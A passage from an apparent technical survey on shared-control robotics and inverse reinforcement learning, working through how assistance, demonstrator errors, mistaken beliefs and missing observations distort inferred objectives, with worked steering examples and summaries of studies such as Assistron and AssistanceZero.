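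Agreement between calls is a useful filter, and removing it increased false predictions. But if the model makes the same error every time, all the calls will agree on the wrong answer, and the confirmation step has to catch it.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the movement planner with π0.5, an earlier robot model in the same family as π∗0.6. The user says what they want, so the system does not have to predict a goal. The robot model moves the arm by itself until it is about to grasp or release something, which is where such models fail most often. The system then gives the user control of the gripper, and the user guides the arm with a joystick. The user can also take over at any other time.

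While the user is guiding the arm, the system combines the two sources as Trautman proposed. It treats the robot model's range of possible movements as a prior and the joystick command u as a noisy measurement of the movement a that the user intends:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) · p(a)

The designers choose how much noise to assume in the joystick input, and assuming less makes the arm follow the joystick more closely. Song and colleagues compared this probabilistic method with ordinary blending on a task where the arm put a grape into a drawer, and the arm took significantly shorter paths with the probabilistic method. They explain that the robot model often has several reasonable movements available, and a plain average can combine the user's command with one that conflicts with it. This result gives Trautman's argument some of the experimental support it had lacked, although the measured harm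 was a longer path rather than a collision.

Seventeen people who were new to the system then rearranged a table in five steps, including opening a drawer and putting a pen into a cup. They had seven minutes:

| Method | Steps completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Robot model alone, with spoken commands | 13.7% | Always ran out of time |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |

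By these measures Assistron was slightly worse than a plain joystick, but it took less effort to use. People gave input for 56.5 per cent of the time, or about 183 seconds, and used the joystick for only 135 of those seconds. They reported much less mental and physical effort (p < 0.001 for both) and rated the system as quicker, although it was actually slower. The assistance saved the most time for people who were slowest with the joystick alone. But people trusted Assistron less than the joystick and were less inclined to say that it did what they wanted, the same trade-off as in Javdani's grasping study.

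All the participants in both studies were able-bodied, but the intended users of such systems often have disabilities. Someone who finds a joystick painful to use might accept a slower robot, or more mistakes, in return for less effort, but neither study measured how much more of either they would tolerate.

The pretrained models also leave out most of what IRL was supposed to provide. Casper represents an intention as a skill and an object, and Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't yet handle the path or style of a movement. Assistron's movements come from a model that copies its demonstrators, so how far the arm stays from a full glass reflects their habits. The user can correct it with the joystick, but the system assumes that corrections resemble movements the model might have made. If the user wants something quite different, the model's output will oppose their input, and their correction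 changes only that movement because the model doesn't learn from it.

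## When the person is being helped: the assumption of unassisted behaviour

A system that learned from its users' corrections would be learning from people who were already being assisted. Most methods for inferring an objective assume that people act unassisted, and designers can break that assumption in two ways. They can fit a model to unassisted people and use it to predict how people behave with assistance, or they can record people while the assistance is on and analyse the recordings as if it had been off.

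A one-step steering problem is enough to show both errors. Staying in the lane takes 1 unit of steering, of which the driver supplies u_H and the machine u_A. The driver minimises

4(1 − u_H − u_A)² + u_H²

The bracket is the shortfall, meaning the steering that nobody supplied. The 4 is the tracking weight, which sets how much a shortfall matters compared with effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u_H to zero gives

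u_H = 4 × shortfall, or equivalently u_H = 0.8(1 − u_A)

Alone, the driver supplies 0.8 and accepts a shortfall of 0.2. If the machine supplies 0.5, the driver supplies 0.4 and the shortfall is 0.1. The driver works half as hard and stays closer to the lane, though the objective is the same.

A policy cloned from manual driving would still predict a push of 0.8. An objective inferred from manual driving should predict better, because a program can put the machine's 0.5 into the formula and get 0.4. This is a large part of the case for using IRL in shared control, because what people want should stay the same even though their behaviour changes when they are helped.

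### Forty-two people at a steering wheel

In *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, Inga, Eitel and colleagues tested whether people's objective stays the same when they are assisted. Their 42 participants, with an average age of 23, turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a line that scrolled down a screen. Each person did this for four minutes alone and four minutes with haptic assistance, in random order. The analysis covered only about 15 seconds of each run, starting three and a half minutes in, when participants had got used to the wheel. That stretch of line was the same for every participant in both runs, and none of them knew which part would be analysed.

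The machine chose its torque by minimising a cost over the next second, with a weight of 5 on the squared tracking error and 1 on the squared torque, without accounting for the person's torque. The researchers deliberately kept the help weak so that the machine could not follow the line by itself. For a stationary target, it would turn the wheel only about four fifths of the way, because of those weights and the wheel's centring spring.

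To infer each person's weights, Inga and colleagues used the maximum-entropy method for continuous movements, with one addition. Their model of the wheel includes the machine's torque:

next state = A · (state) + B_H u_H + B_A u_A

The matrix A describes how the wheel moves by itself, and B_H and B_A describe the effects of the person's torque and the machine's torque, u_A. In the manual run, u_A was zero. For the assisted run, the program set u_A to the machine's logged torque at every moment and searched for the weights that made the person's torque the best addition to it.

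The weight on wheel speed came out as zero for all 42 people. The one remaining number for each person and run, the tracking weight relative to the torque weight, differed between the runs (p < 0.001). The test that Inga and colleagues used ranks people by the size of their change, then adds up the ranks of those who changed in the less common direction. That sum was 3, out of a total of 903 for all 42 ranks. At most two people can have gone against the rest, and their changes must have been among the smallest.

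For one participant in the study by Inga and colleagues, the wheel followed the line about equally well with and without help. The weights from the manual run reproduced the wheel's movement in both cases, but not the torque the participant applied when the help was on. A haptic system depends on predicting that torque because the system and the user turn the same wheel. Inga and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong prediction will work against its user, who may dislike it, and that the two together may even become unstable. They recommend inferring the user's objective from assisted rather than manual operation.

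The shift in weights is a result for the whole group, while the failed torque prediction is an example from one person. Both depend on an estimate of the person's torque, because the wheel had only an angle sensor. The researchers calculated the total torque needed to produce the recorded movement and subtracted the machine's logged torque, so any error in the logged torque produces an equal and opposite error in the estimate.

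Suppose that in the lane example the motor delivers 0.45 when the log records 0.5. The driver supplies 0.44, for a total of 0.89. The program subtracts the logged 0.5, attributes the remaining 0.39 to the driver, and infers a tracking weight of 0.39/0.11, or about 3.5 instead of 4. A fault like this would occur only in the assisted run and could shift every driver's inferred weight in the same direction. The study shows no sign of such a fault, but a torque sensor would have ruled it out.

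### Changed aims or changed expectations

Read literally, the result means that people care about accuracy to a different degree when a machine helps them. It could also mean that they wanted the same thing in both runs and that the model misdescribed how they anticipated the help. The fitting method assumes that the person knows the machine's torque over the whole 15 seconds in advance and cannot influence it. But people can only guess what the machine will do next, and they could influence its torque because the machine calculated it from the position of the wheel, so a person who pushed less got more help.

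Small departures from these assumptions have a large effect on the inferred weight. Take three drivers who all have a true tracking weight of 4. A program divides each driver's effort by the shortfall to recover the weight:

| What the driver believes | What the machine does | Driver's push | Shortfall | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine will supply 0.4 | Supplies 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 24 |
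| The machine will supply 0.6 | Supplies 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| The machine covers half of whatever I leave | Does exactly that, supplying 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |

The driver in the last row understands the machine perfectly. Easing off reduces this driver's accuracy by only half as much as it would without the machine, so easing off is sensible. A program that treats the machine's 0.25 as fixed wrongly infers that the driver is indifferent to accuracy.

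Several driver models do include expectations. *Towards a Driver Model to Clarify Cooperation Between Drivers and Haptic Guidance* describes a driver who has a wheel angle in mind and converts it into torque in two ways. One uses the driver's belief about the wheel's compliance, which is how far it turns for a given torque. The other is a direct correction based on the forces the driver feels. The model represented drivers' torque well with and without haptic guidance.

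Zhao, Pano and colleagues (2020), in *Driver Model Validation through Interaction with Varying Levels of Haptic Guidance*, connected this kind of model to a driving simulator and varied the strength of the guidance. They could adapt the model to each strength by adjusting only the number that represents how compliant the driver believes the wheel to be. When they estimated this number over time, the estimate changed consistently with the strength of the guidance. Guidance makes the wheel turn further for the same push, so a driver who has noticed this will push less. This shows that changed expectations can account for a change in steering, but it doesn't rule out changed aims, since the model has no cost function in which they could appear.

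*Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) compared two models of how six people steered in a simulator whose steering system sometimes intervened. One was a conventional optimal-control model, and the other treated driver and machine as players in a game at a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. The game model fitted three drivers significantly better, and the two models fitted the other three equally well. Some people apparently take the machine's strategy into account when they steer, although six drivers are too few to show how common this is.

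*Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* also works out a Stackelberg version, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The driver in the last row of the table is a Stackelberg leader, who chooses a push knowing how the machine will respond.

Separating a person's aims from their expectations takes more than one level of help. A push of 0.4 fits a tracking weight of 4 and an expected help of 0.5, but it also fits a weight of 1 and an expected help of 0.2. An experimenter could try help of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the person's aims are constant and they know what help to expect, they should push 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a weight of 4 will explain all three. In a simulator, the experimenter could also switch the machine off without warning. A driver who expected help of 0.5 will still push 0.4 at first, before there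 is time to react, and that push reveals the expectation. Inga and colleagues used a single level of help and no surprises, so their data can't separate aims from expectations.

Statistical methods can infer beliefs. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated an agent that sees an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and has to remember it to choose the correct arm at the top. From fewer than 100 steps of the agent's behaviour, their program inferred how quickly its memory decayed, which explained its wrong turns as the result of false beliefs. An assistant could then choose between giving a hint and giving direct advice. However, the program was given the agent's goal. In shared control, both the person's goal and the help they expect would be unknown, so their actions would be ambiguous in the same way as the push of 0.4.

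The question hardly matters if the designer keeps the machine exactly as it was during the recordings, because the assisted weights predict the torque either way. But designers usually infer the weights in order to improve the machine, and if the weights contain people's expectations about that machine, they will be wrong as soon as it changes.

### A smaller effect in Minecraft

In the steering studies, two parties hold the same wheel. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a looser kind of help in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. One player builds a house from a blueprint that only they can see, and an assistant has to work out what the house will be and help build it.

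To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model that predicts the builder's actions. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues then cloned the builders' behaviour from the solo sessions, from the assisted sessions and from both together:

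| Model trained on | Error in predicting solo play | Error in predicting assisted play |
|---|---|---|
| Solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Both | 1.89 | 1.99 |

The error is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. A lower error means better predictions. On assisted play, the assisted model's error was 0.09 lower than the solo model's, so it gave people's actions about 9 per cent more probability (e^0.09 ≈ 1.09).

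Each model did better on the kind of play it had learned from, as expected if people behave differently with a helper. But with only five people and nine sessions of each kind, this small gap could be due to chance. The amount of data made more difference. The model trained on all the sessions did better on assisted play than the model trained only on assisted sessions, even though half of its data was unassisted. A designer with few recordings should probably keep the unassisted ones.

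One likely reason for the small effect is that the helper's work is visible. When the helper finishes a wall, the blocks appear in the game state, so even a model trained on solo play won't predict that the builder will build it again. A steering torque leaves no such visible record. The builder's own actions also keep their full effect, whereas a driver's torque combines with the machine's and the car responds to the two together.

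The assisted sessions are also limited, because the helper was a skilled human and the finished assistant is a program. In a later test, people rated the human's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5 and the program's at 3.1. Builders will presumably leave less work to a helper they find less useful, so the recordings may not show how they behave with the program.

### Mistaking the machine's work for the driver's

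The error can also run the other way, when somebody analyses recordings of assisted operation as if they were manual. In the lane example, the driver pushes 0.4, the machine adds 0.5 and the true tracking weight is 4. The inferred weight depends on what the program assumes about the help:

| What the program assumes | Driver's effort | Shortfall | Inferred tracking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver did all the steering | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
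| The driver pushed 0.4 and nothing else acted on the wheel | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| The driver pushed 0.4 and the machine pushed 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The weight of 9 comes from a log of only the wheel's movement. The weight of 0.67 comes from a log of the driver's force combined with a model of a car without assistance. A machine that optimised each objective on its own would supply 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 units of steering respectively.

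The underestimate is easier to catch than the overestimate, because the program's model predicts 0.4 units of steering and the car received 0.9. The overestimate produces no such mismatch, because everything in the log is consistent with a determined driver working alone.

*Driving with a Haptic Guidance System in Degraded Visibility Conditions* (2022) reports how people's steering changed when they were assisted. Fifteen people drove a winding road in a simulator at 64 kilometres per hour, with and without fog, and with and without haptic guidance set to do about half the work. This wheel had a torque sensor. With guidance on, a measure of the drivers' total torque fell to about half, and they reversed the direction of the wheel less often.

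The researchers then fitted a standard steering model that predicts the wheel angle from a far point the driver sees, used to anticipate bends, and a near point, used to correct the car's position in the lane. Guidance strengthened both responses in the fitted model. If the model described the drivers alone, this would mean that people who were pushing half as hard were correcting their position more vigorously. Fog also strengthened the correction response, but in fog the drivers really were making more small corrections. The researchers point out that a model given only the wheel angle cannot distinguish these cases, and they treat the fitted numbers as a description of driver and machine together.

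The problem wasn't visible in the goodness of fit either, because the model reproduced the wheel angle about as well with guidance as without it (p = 0.70 for the difference). Guidance also reduced corner-cutting, so an IRL program that treated these recordings as manual driving would probably infer a stronger preference for the middle of the lane than the drivers had.

Assistance can make people seem either more or less careful than they are. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) starts from the problem that drivers adapt to assistance in ways that make them less safe. If drivers go faster because they trust the guidance to keep them in the lane, a program that doesn't account for the guidance will overestimate how much they like speed or underestimate how much they care about avoiding the lane edge.

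### A guess that confirms itself

A system that infers the user's goal during the task can make this error within a second or two. Imagine a robot arm with a cup and a bottle in front of it. The system gives the cup a probability of 0.6 and starts moving the arm towards it. Suppose that in manual operation a movement like this would be twice as likely from someone who wanted the cup as from someone who wanted the bottle. If the program reads its own movement as the user's, the odds on the cup double at every step:

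| Steps taken by the machine | Odds on the cup | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |

The user has done nothing in the meantime, and the chance that they want the bottle is still 40 per cent. If they now push towards the bottle, and each push is 2-to-1 evidence for it, each push only cancels the machine's next step. The probability stays at 0.92 while the user and the machine pull in opposite directions.

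Dragan and Srinivasa's way of predicting goals, which compares the path so far with the direct route, is open to this fault, because with help on the machine has produced part of the path. Javdani and colleagues warn that such shortcuts create "positive feedback", and in hindsight optimisation they infer the goal from the user's inputs only. Their rule multiplies the probabilities of those inputs:

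P(inputs | goal) = π(u₁ | x₁, goal) · π(u₂ | x₂, goal) · …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the positions of the arm when the user gave each input. The program evaluates each input based on where the arm was at the time, regardless of who moved it there. If the user does nothing, the probabilities do not change.

That last property is safe but wastes information, because a user's inaction can be evidence. A user who watches the arm head for the wrong item will usually object eventually. If people objected to half of the machine's wrong moves and to none of its right ones, the absence of an objection would be 2-to-1 evidence that a move was right, and the probabilities in the table would be correct. To use that evidence, the system needs an estimate of how often people object when they have help, which manual recordings can't provide.

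Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that users act as if the machine weren't there, so inferences from the inputs that people do give can also be wrong. In their grasping study, one participant did not move the arm along one of its three directions in any trial with hindsight optimisation, because the assistance always moved it that way. A program that treated these inputs as unassisted would infer that the participant didn't care about that direction.

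### Putting the help into the model

The simplest repair for recordings is to include u_A in the model of the machine, as Inga and colleagues did. This restores the correct weight of 4 in the lane example. It needs little beyond a properly kept log and some assumption about what the person expects from the machine. That assumption can go badly wrong, as it did for the drivers with inferred weights of 24 and 1.8.

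Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, include the driver's reliance on assistance in their model. The modelled driver steers by a weighted combination of what they see of the road ahead and the guidance they feel through the steering wheel. The researchers identified the model's parameters separately for manual driving and for driving with haptic guidance. A difference in reliance can then explain why one driver follows the guidance and another ignores it, so there is no need to assume that they want different things.

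Javdani and colleagues also describe a model by Nikolaidis and others in which the system learns during use how adaptable each user is, meaning how likely they are to change their goal in response to the machine. This model is more general than Javdani and colleagues' own, but it is too slow to compute when movements are continuous.

### Learning again while the help is on

All of these models describe how people respond to one particular assistant. If the designer uses a model to improve the assistant, people may respond to the new one differently. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, proposed in 2016 to alternate between the two:

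1. Fit a model of the user to manual operation.
2. Use the model to choose the help, and record people using it.
3. Add these recordings to all the earlier assisted ones and fit a new model of the user.
4. Choose the help again with the new model, and repeat.

Recordings of assisted operation are scarce at first, so the new model stays close to the manual one. Among all the models that reproduce the recorded feature averages, the program picks the one with the smallest divergence from the manual model, defined as

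KL = Σ P_new ln(P_new / P_manual)

where the sum runs over the possible inputs. The solution multiplies each manual probability by a factor that depends only on the features:

P_new(u) ∝ P_manual(u) · e^(λf(u))

A feature f might be 1 when the user lets go of the joystick and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in one situation the probability of letting go is 20 per cent under the manual model, but with help on, people let go 60 per cent of the time. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so the factor e^λ is 6. In another situation, where the manual probability was 10 per cent, the same factor raises it to 40 per cent. The relative probabilities of pushing left or right, which this feature doesn't measure, are the same as in manual operation.

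The features can also depend on the last few moves of the user and the system. This lets the model predict that a user will resist a certain kind of help, so the system can avoid giving it. To choose an action, the system simulates the user's reactions over a short period and adds up the predicted cost, including that of any struggle between them.

Step 3 keeps the old recordings for the same reason as DAgger, the algorithm that collects corrections while a copied policy drives. New help leads users into new situations, where a model fitted only to the old ones will make mistakes. But DAgger's expert gives the same answer in a given state however often the policy changes, while users may keep changing as they get used to the machine or learn the task. A model that covers only the last few moves will miss these slow changes.

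Alternating doesn't correct an error in how the program interprets the recordings. Suppose the machine in the lane example always supplies half of the steering the program predicts the driver would do alone. The first round uses manual recordings and finds the correct weight of 4, so the machine supplies 0.4. If the program then attributes all the steering to the driver, the next rounds give weights of 7.3 and 7.9, and the estimate settles at 8. If it logs the driver's force and ignores the help, the estimate settles at 1.3. The estimate stays at 4 only if the program includes u_A. Both wrong estimates stop changing after a few rounds, which a designer might take for a sign of success.

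Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa built a game in which players steer a robot across a grid using separate modes for left-right and up-down movement, while the system can switch modes for them. They were preparing to test it with people online and had no results to report. The longer 2017 account of hindsight optimisation still assumes that users ignore the help.

*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) returns to the idea with a different mathematical basis. It combines identification of the user and design of the assistance in one scheme. The user and the assistance system are players in a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, each minimising its own cost. The paper describes this as the first proof of concept for adaptive shared control of this type, and its evidence comes from simulations. Simulations can check that the mathematics works when users behave as the model assumes, but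 Inga's results cast doubt on whether real users do.

### Demonstrations recorded with help on

Robotics researchers often collect demonstrations by having someone operate the robot remotely, and they have a practical reason to record with assistance on, since it makes the operator's work easier. *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that build on this, Human-Agent Joint Learning and Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy. Both start with a weak or artificial assistant that helps operators produce better demonstrations, then retrain it on those demonstrations and gradually give it more of the work.

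The loop resembles the 2016 proposal, but it relearns how to do the task, whereas Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa wanted to relearn how the user reacts. This is reasonable for a robot that will eventually work alone, because behaviour cloning only needs examples of good movements, no matter who contributed what.

It does matter if the retrained policy goes back to helping a person. In the lane example, a policy that copied the joint result would supply 0.9 units of steering. If the driver still added 0.4 out of habit, the total would be 1.3 and the car would overshoot. The assistant needs to learn either the machine's part of the demonstration or the part the person leaves undone, and both require separate records of the person's and the machine's commands.

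Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with stiffness, which is how strongly a robot arm resists being pushed away from its commanded position. Some policies learn a stiffness along with their own movements. If a person then takes over steering the arm, that stiffness may be poorly suited to the person's movements or make the arm unstable.

The robot's settings also affect the recording, even when the robot gives no active help. When people guide a robot's arm by hand to teach it, the arm has to be soft enough to move. This softness weakens the contact forces, so a program that infers stiffness from those forces may recommend too little for hard surfaces.

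Wang and colleagues avoided this by recording in a simulator, where a stiff robot can't break anything. One of them gave 16 demonstrations of each of three tasks, such as opening a cabinet door. Their program used the contact forces to calculate how stiff the robot should be in each direction, making it soft where the surroundings are stiff and stiff where they give way. They then trained a policy to predict this stiffness from the images of a camera on the robot's wrist. The operator controls where the hand goes, and the policy sets the stiffness between 300 and 3,000 newtons per metre. In a user study, the system was about as safe as a constantly soft arm and as efficient as a constantly stiff one.

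Anyone who records new demonstrations with such a system should log the stiffness as well as the operator's commands. If an operator places the target position 1 centimetre inside the surface of a vase, the arm presses with about 3 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest. The command is the same in both cases, so without the stiffness an IRL program can't infer how hard the arm was wiping, let alone whether the operator wanted it to wipe that hard. If the assistant is retrained between sessions, the log should also identify the version in use, because operators used to one version may push differently against the next.

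## When the demonstrator makes mistakes: the assumption of optimal behaviour

A program can learn the wrong objective even from a complete log of a person working without help, because people make mistakes. The harm depends mainly on whether those mistakes average out.

In the earlier one-step steering problem, now without a machine, the driver minimises 4(1 − u)² + u². The best push is 0.8, and dividing it by the shortfall of 0.2 gives back the tracking weight of 4. If the driver's hand is unsteady and a typical push misses 0.8 by 0.1 in either direction, the average push over 100 drives will usually fall between 0.78 and 0.82, and the inferred weight between 3.5 and 4.6. Over 10,000 drives, the range for the weight shrinks to between 3.95 and 4.05. But if the driver always pushes 0.1 too little, every push is 0.7, the inferred weight is 2.3, and more recordings only increase the statistical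 confidence in that wrong value.

The noisily optimal model suits a driver who makes random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that assuming the wrong noise level does not affect the ranking of policies, provided that the same level applies to all the recordings. There is no similar guarantee for a driver who always falls short of optimal behaviour.

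### Limited skill and clumsy controls

Poor controls can make a person look careless. Suppose a stiff steering wheel raises the driver's effort penalty from u² to 2u². The best push then falls to 0.67. A program that assumes a normal wheel infers a tracking weight of 0.67/0.33, or 2, which is half the weight the driver actually gives to staying in the lane. A weak arm on a normal wheel would have the same effect, and this may have happened in Inga's tracking study.

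Skill also affects what people attempt. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, studied a shopping task in which a person and a robot filled a basket together. Only the person knew the shopping list, and neither could pick up every item. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a glass jar is on the list, and assumes that someone who wants the jar will go for it 90 per cent of the time. If the person walks past, the estimate drops to 9 per cent. But a person who can't pick up jars, and knows it, would walk past whether or not the jar was on the list, so the robot should have kept its estimate at 50 per cent.

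Lee and colleagues' remedy is to separate what a person tries to do from what happens:

P(next state | state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, outcome) · P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over success and failure. The first factor describes the physics, and the second is the person's capability, which the robot estimates by counting successes and failures. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then sees one real success and seven real failures, it puts the chance of success at 2 in 10. This lets the robot treat a dropped can as a failed attempt to pick it up.

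In an experiment with 28 people, teams scored higher with this method, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. The robot also tried to teach people about its own limits, so the gain doesn't come only from a better model of the person. The method requires the robot to observe what the person attempted, which a recording of only the basket's final contents doesn't show.

### A driver who misjudges the steering

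Someone with wrong beliefs about a machine may choose exactly the right action for the machine they imagine. Consider a driver who believes that the steering is half as strong as it is. They minimise

4(1 − 0.5u)² + u²

and setting the derivative to zero gives u = 1. The driver expects this push to produce half a unit of steering and accepts the other half as a shortfall. In fact the car turns by the full unit and ends up exactly on target.

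An observer who assumes that the driver knows the steering has to explain why anybody would push until there was no shortfall at all. If effort costs cu², the best push satisfies

4(1 − u) = cu

At u = 1 the left side is zero, so c must be zero, and the observer concludes that the driver does not mind effort. The observer could instead keep the weight of 4 and the normal penalty on effort, and solve for the target T, which gives 4(T − 1) = 1, so T = 1.25. In that case the driver would have been aiming 0.25 units beyond the lane centre and stopped short to save effort.

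Each explanation fits the recording perfectly, but they lead to different assistants. An assistant built on the assumption that effort carries no penalty will supply one full unit, which is fine for the car. An assistant with a target of 1.25, and a motor whose effort really does carry almost no penalty, will steer the car nearly a quarter of a unit too far.

The opposite belief makes a driver look indifferent to tracking. A driver who thinks the steering is twice as strong as it is will push only 0.47, and the observer will infer a tracking weight of 0.89 instead of 4.

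In an ordinary car such beliefs don't last, because the driver sees the car turn too far and corrects it within a second or so. They last longer when the response is delayed or hard to interpret. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites evidence that people underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over chance events.

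### Working out what the user believes

IRL normally takes the machine's behaviour as known and looks for the objective. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead gave people tasks with a known objective and looked for the beliefs about the machine that would make their actions sensible.

Their demonstrator is noisily optimal, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but plans with a private model of the machine, T:

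Q(s,a) = average of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′), over the next states s′ that T predicts

The program is given R and searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable. In the steering example, let g be how strong the driver believes the steering is. The best push satisfies u = 4g(1 − gu). If the recorded push is 1, the program solves 4g(1 − g) = 1, and the only solution is g = 0.5, the driver's actual belief.

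The answer is not usually that clear. A push of 0.8 has two solutions, g = 1 and g = 0.25, so it could come from a driver who knows how strongly the steering responds or from one who badly underestimates it. Recording the same people with a stiffer wheel would distinguish the two. If the wheel doubled the effort penalty, the first driver would push 0.67 and the second 0.44.

Reddy and colleagues had the same problem in a more extreme form. If people demonstrate only one task, anything they do is consistent with the assumption that they expect every action to lead straight to the goal. The researchers therefore recorded several tasks, and in some experiments they also limited T to movements the real machine could make.

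In a test of the idea, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each a separate task. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, and the order varied between people. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the unassisted play made most sense. One parameter, the speed of the game, mattered much more than the other six. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would also make its forces weaker. They often crashed, seemingly because they underestimated gravity.

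The assistance used this result without needing to know where the player wanted to land. For every key press, it predicted where the player expected the craft to go in the slower game, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real one. People landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for each). They also changed what they were doing much more quickly, at 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), included:

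| Statement | Alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". The last row shows that people felt better obeyed even though the program was replacing their commands. In Javdani's studies, by contrast, people felt less in control with the more capable assistant.

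The misjudgement also seems to have been common. The model that helped each person was based on earlier participants' unassisted rounds, and the researchers got the same model when they later fitted one to that person's own rounds.

It is less certain that the model captured a belief. With assistance the craft flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the pilot believes. The study had no condition in which the program only slowed the craft down. Slow reactions could also make a pilot's play look better suited to a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought.

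The human study didn't infer anybody's objective either. Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simulated person moving around a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons, so that "left" might move them down. Standard IRL assumed that the person knew what each button did, and it learned the wrong rewards. When the program first learned the person's beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known goals, IRL recovered accurate rewards. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. A designer who suspects that a person's beliefs are wrong should therefore record some tasks with known goals.

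### Information the recording lacks

Sometimes the demonstrator makes no mistake and only seems to, because they knew something that the log doesn't contain. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everybody else. If the records leave out blood pressure, an IRL program sees similar patients getting B three times as often as A. The noisily optimal model then gives

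R(B) − R(A) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

and treats a quarter of the decisions as errors. A machine that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. The operator in Trautman's example, who heard the lift coming and steered towards the crowd, would look just as irrational in a log without sound.

Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted well and measure how much information must be missing for that to be true, without trying to recover it. Their program first fits one reward to all the recordings. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory its own adjustments to it, with a penalty that keeps them small and few. They use the total size of the adjustments to measure the missing information.

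They tried this on simulated navigation and on real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure:

| Task | What the program could see | Actions matched before adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices that depend on one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices that depend on separate hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 2.7 |
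| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care | Time and some uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 13.7 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden facts mattered. The size of the adjustments follows the amount of hidden information quite well. It stayed about the same when one hidden fact controlled two choices instead of one, and more than doubled when there were two separate facts. In intensive care, adding uninformative measurements made almost no difference, while adding all the measurements cut the size by more than half. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more from the program.

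After adjustment, the program matched more than 96 per cent of the actions in the simulations and about 90 per cent in intensive care. The adjustments for each trajectory were fitted to that trajectory's own actions, so the improvement means less than it seems to.

The intensive-care data needed adjustments of 5.6 even with every recorded measurement included. The doctors may have seen things at the bedside that nobody wrote down. They may also have disagreed with each other or made mistakes. Because the method assumes good decisions, it would count all of these as missing information. For the designer of a driving assistant, the most useful output is probably the location of the adjustments. If they cluster at one junction, the designer can check what drivers see there.

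### Demonstrators who are still learning

Many IRL methods treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed, but a person's choices change as they gain experience with a new robot or a new kind of film. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn from someone who is still finding out what they like. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

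The answer depends on how the person learns. One assumption is that they are a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward that they missed by not making the best choice every time:

regret after T choices = T · R(best) − Σ R(chosen)

A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, an observer who always predicts that the learner's latest choice is the best one misses out on at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. So the observer can eventually act well on the learner's behalf.

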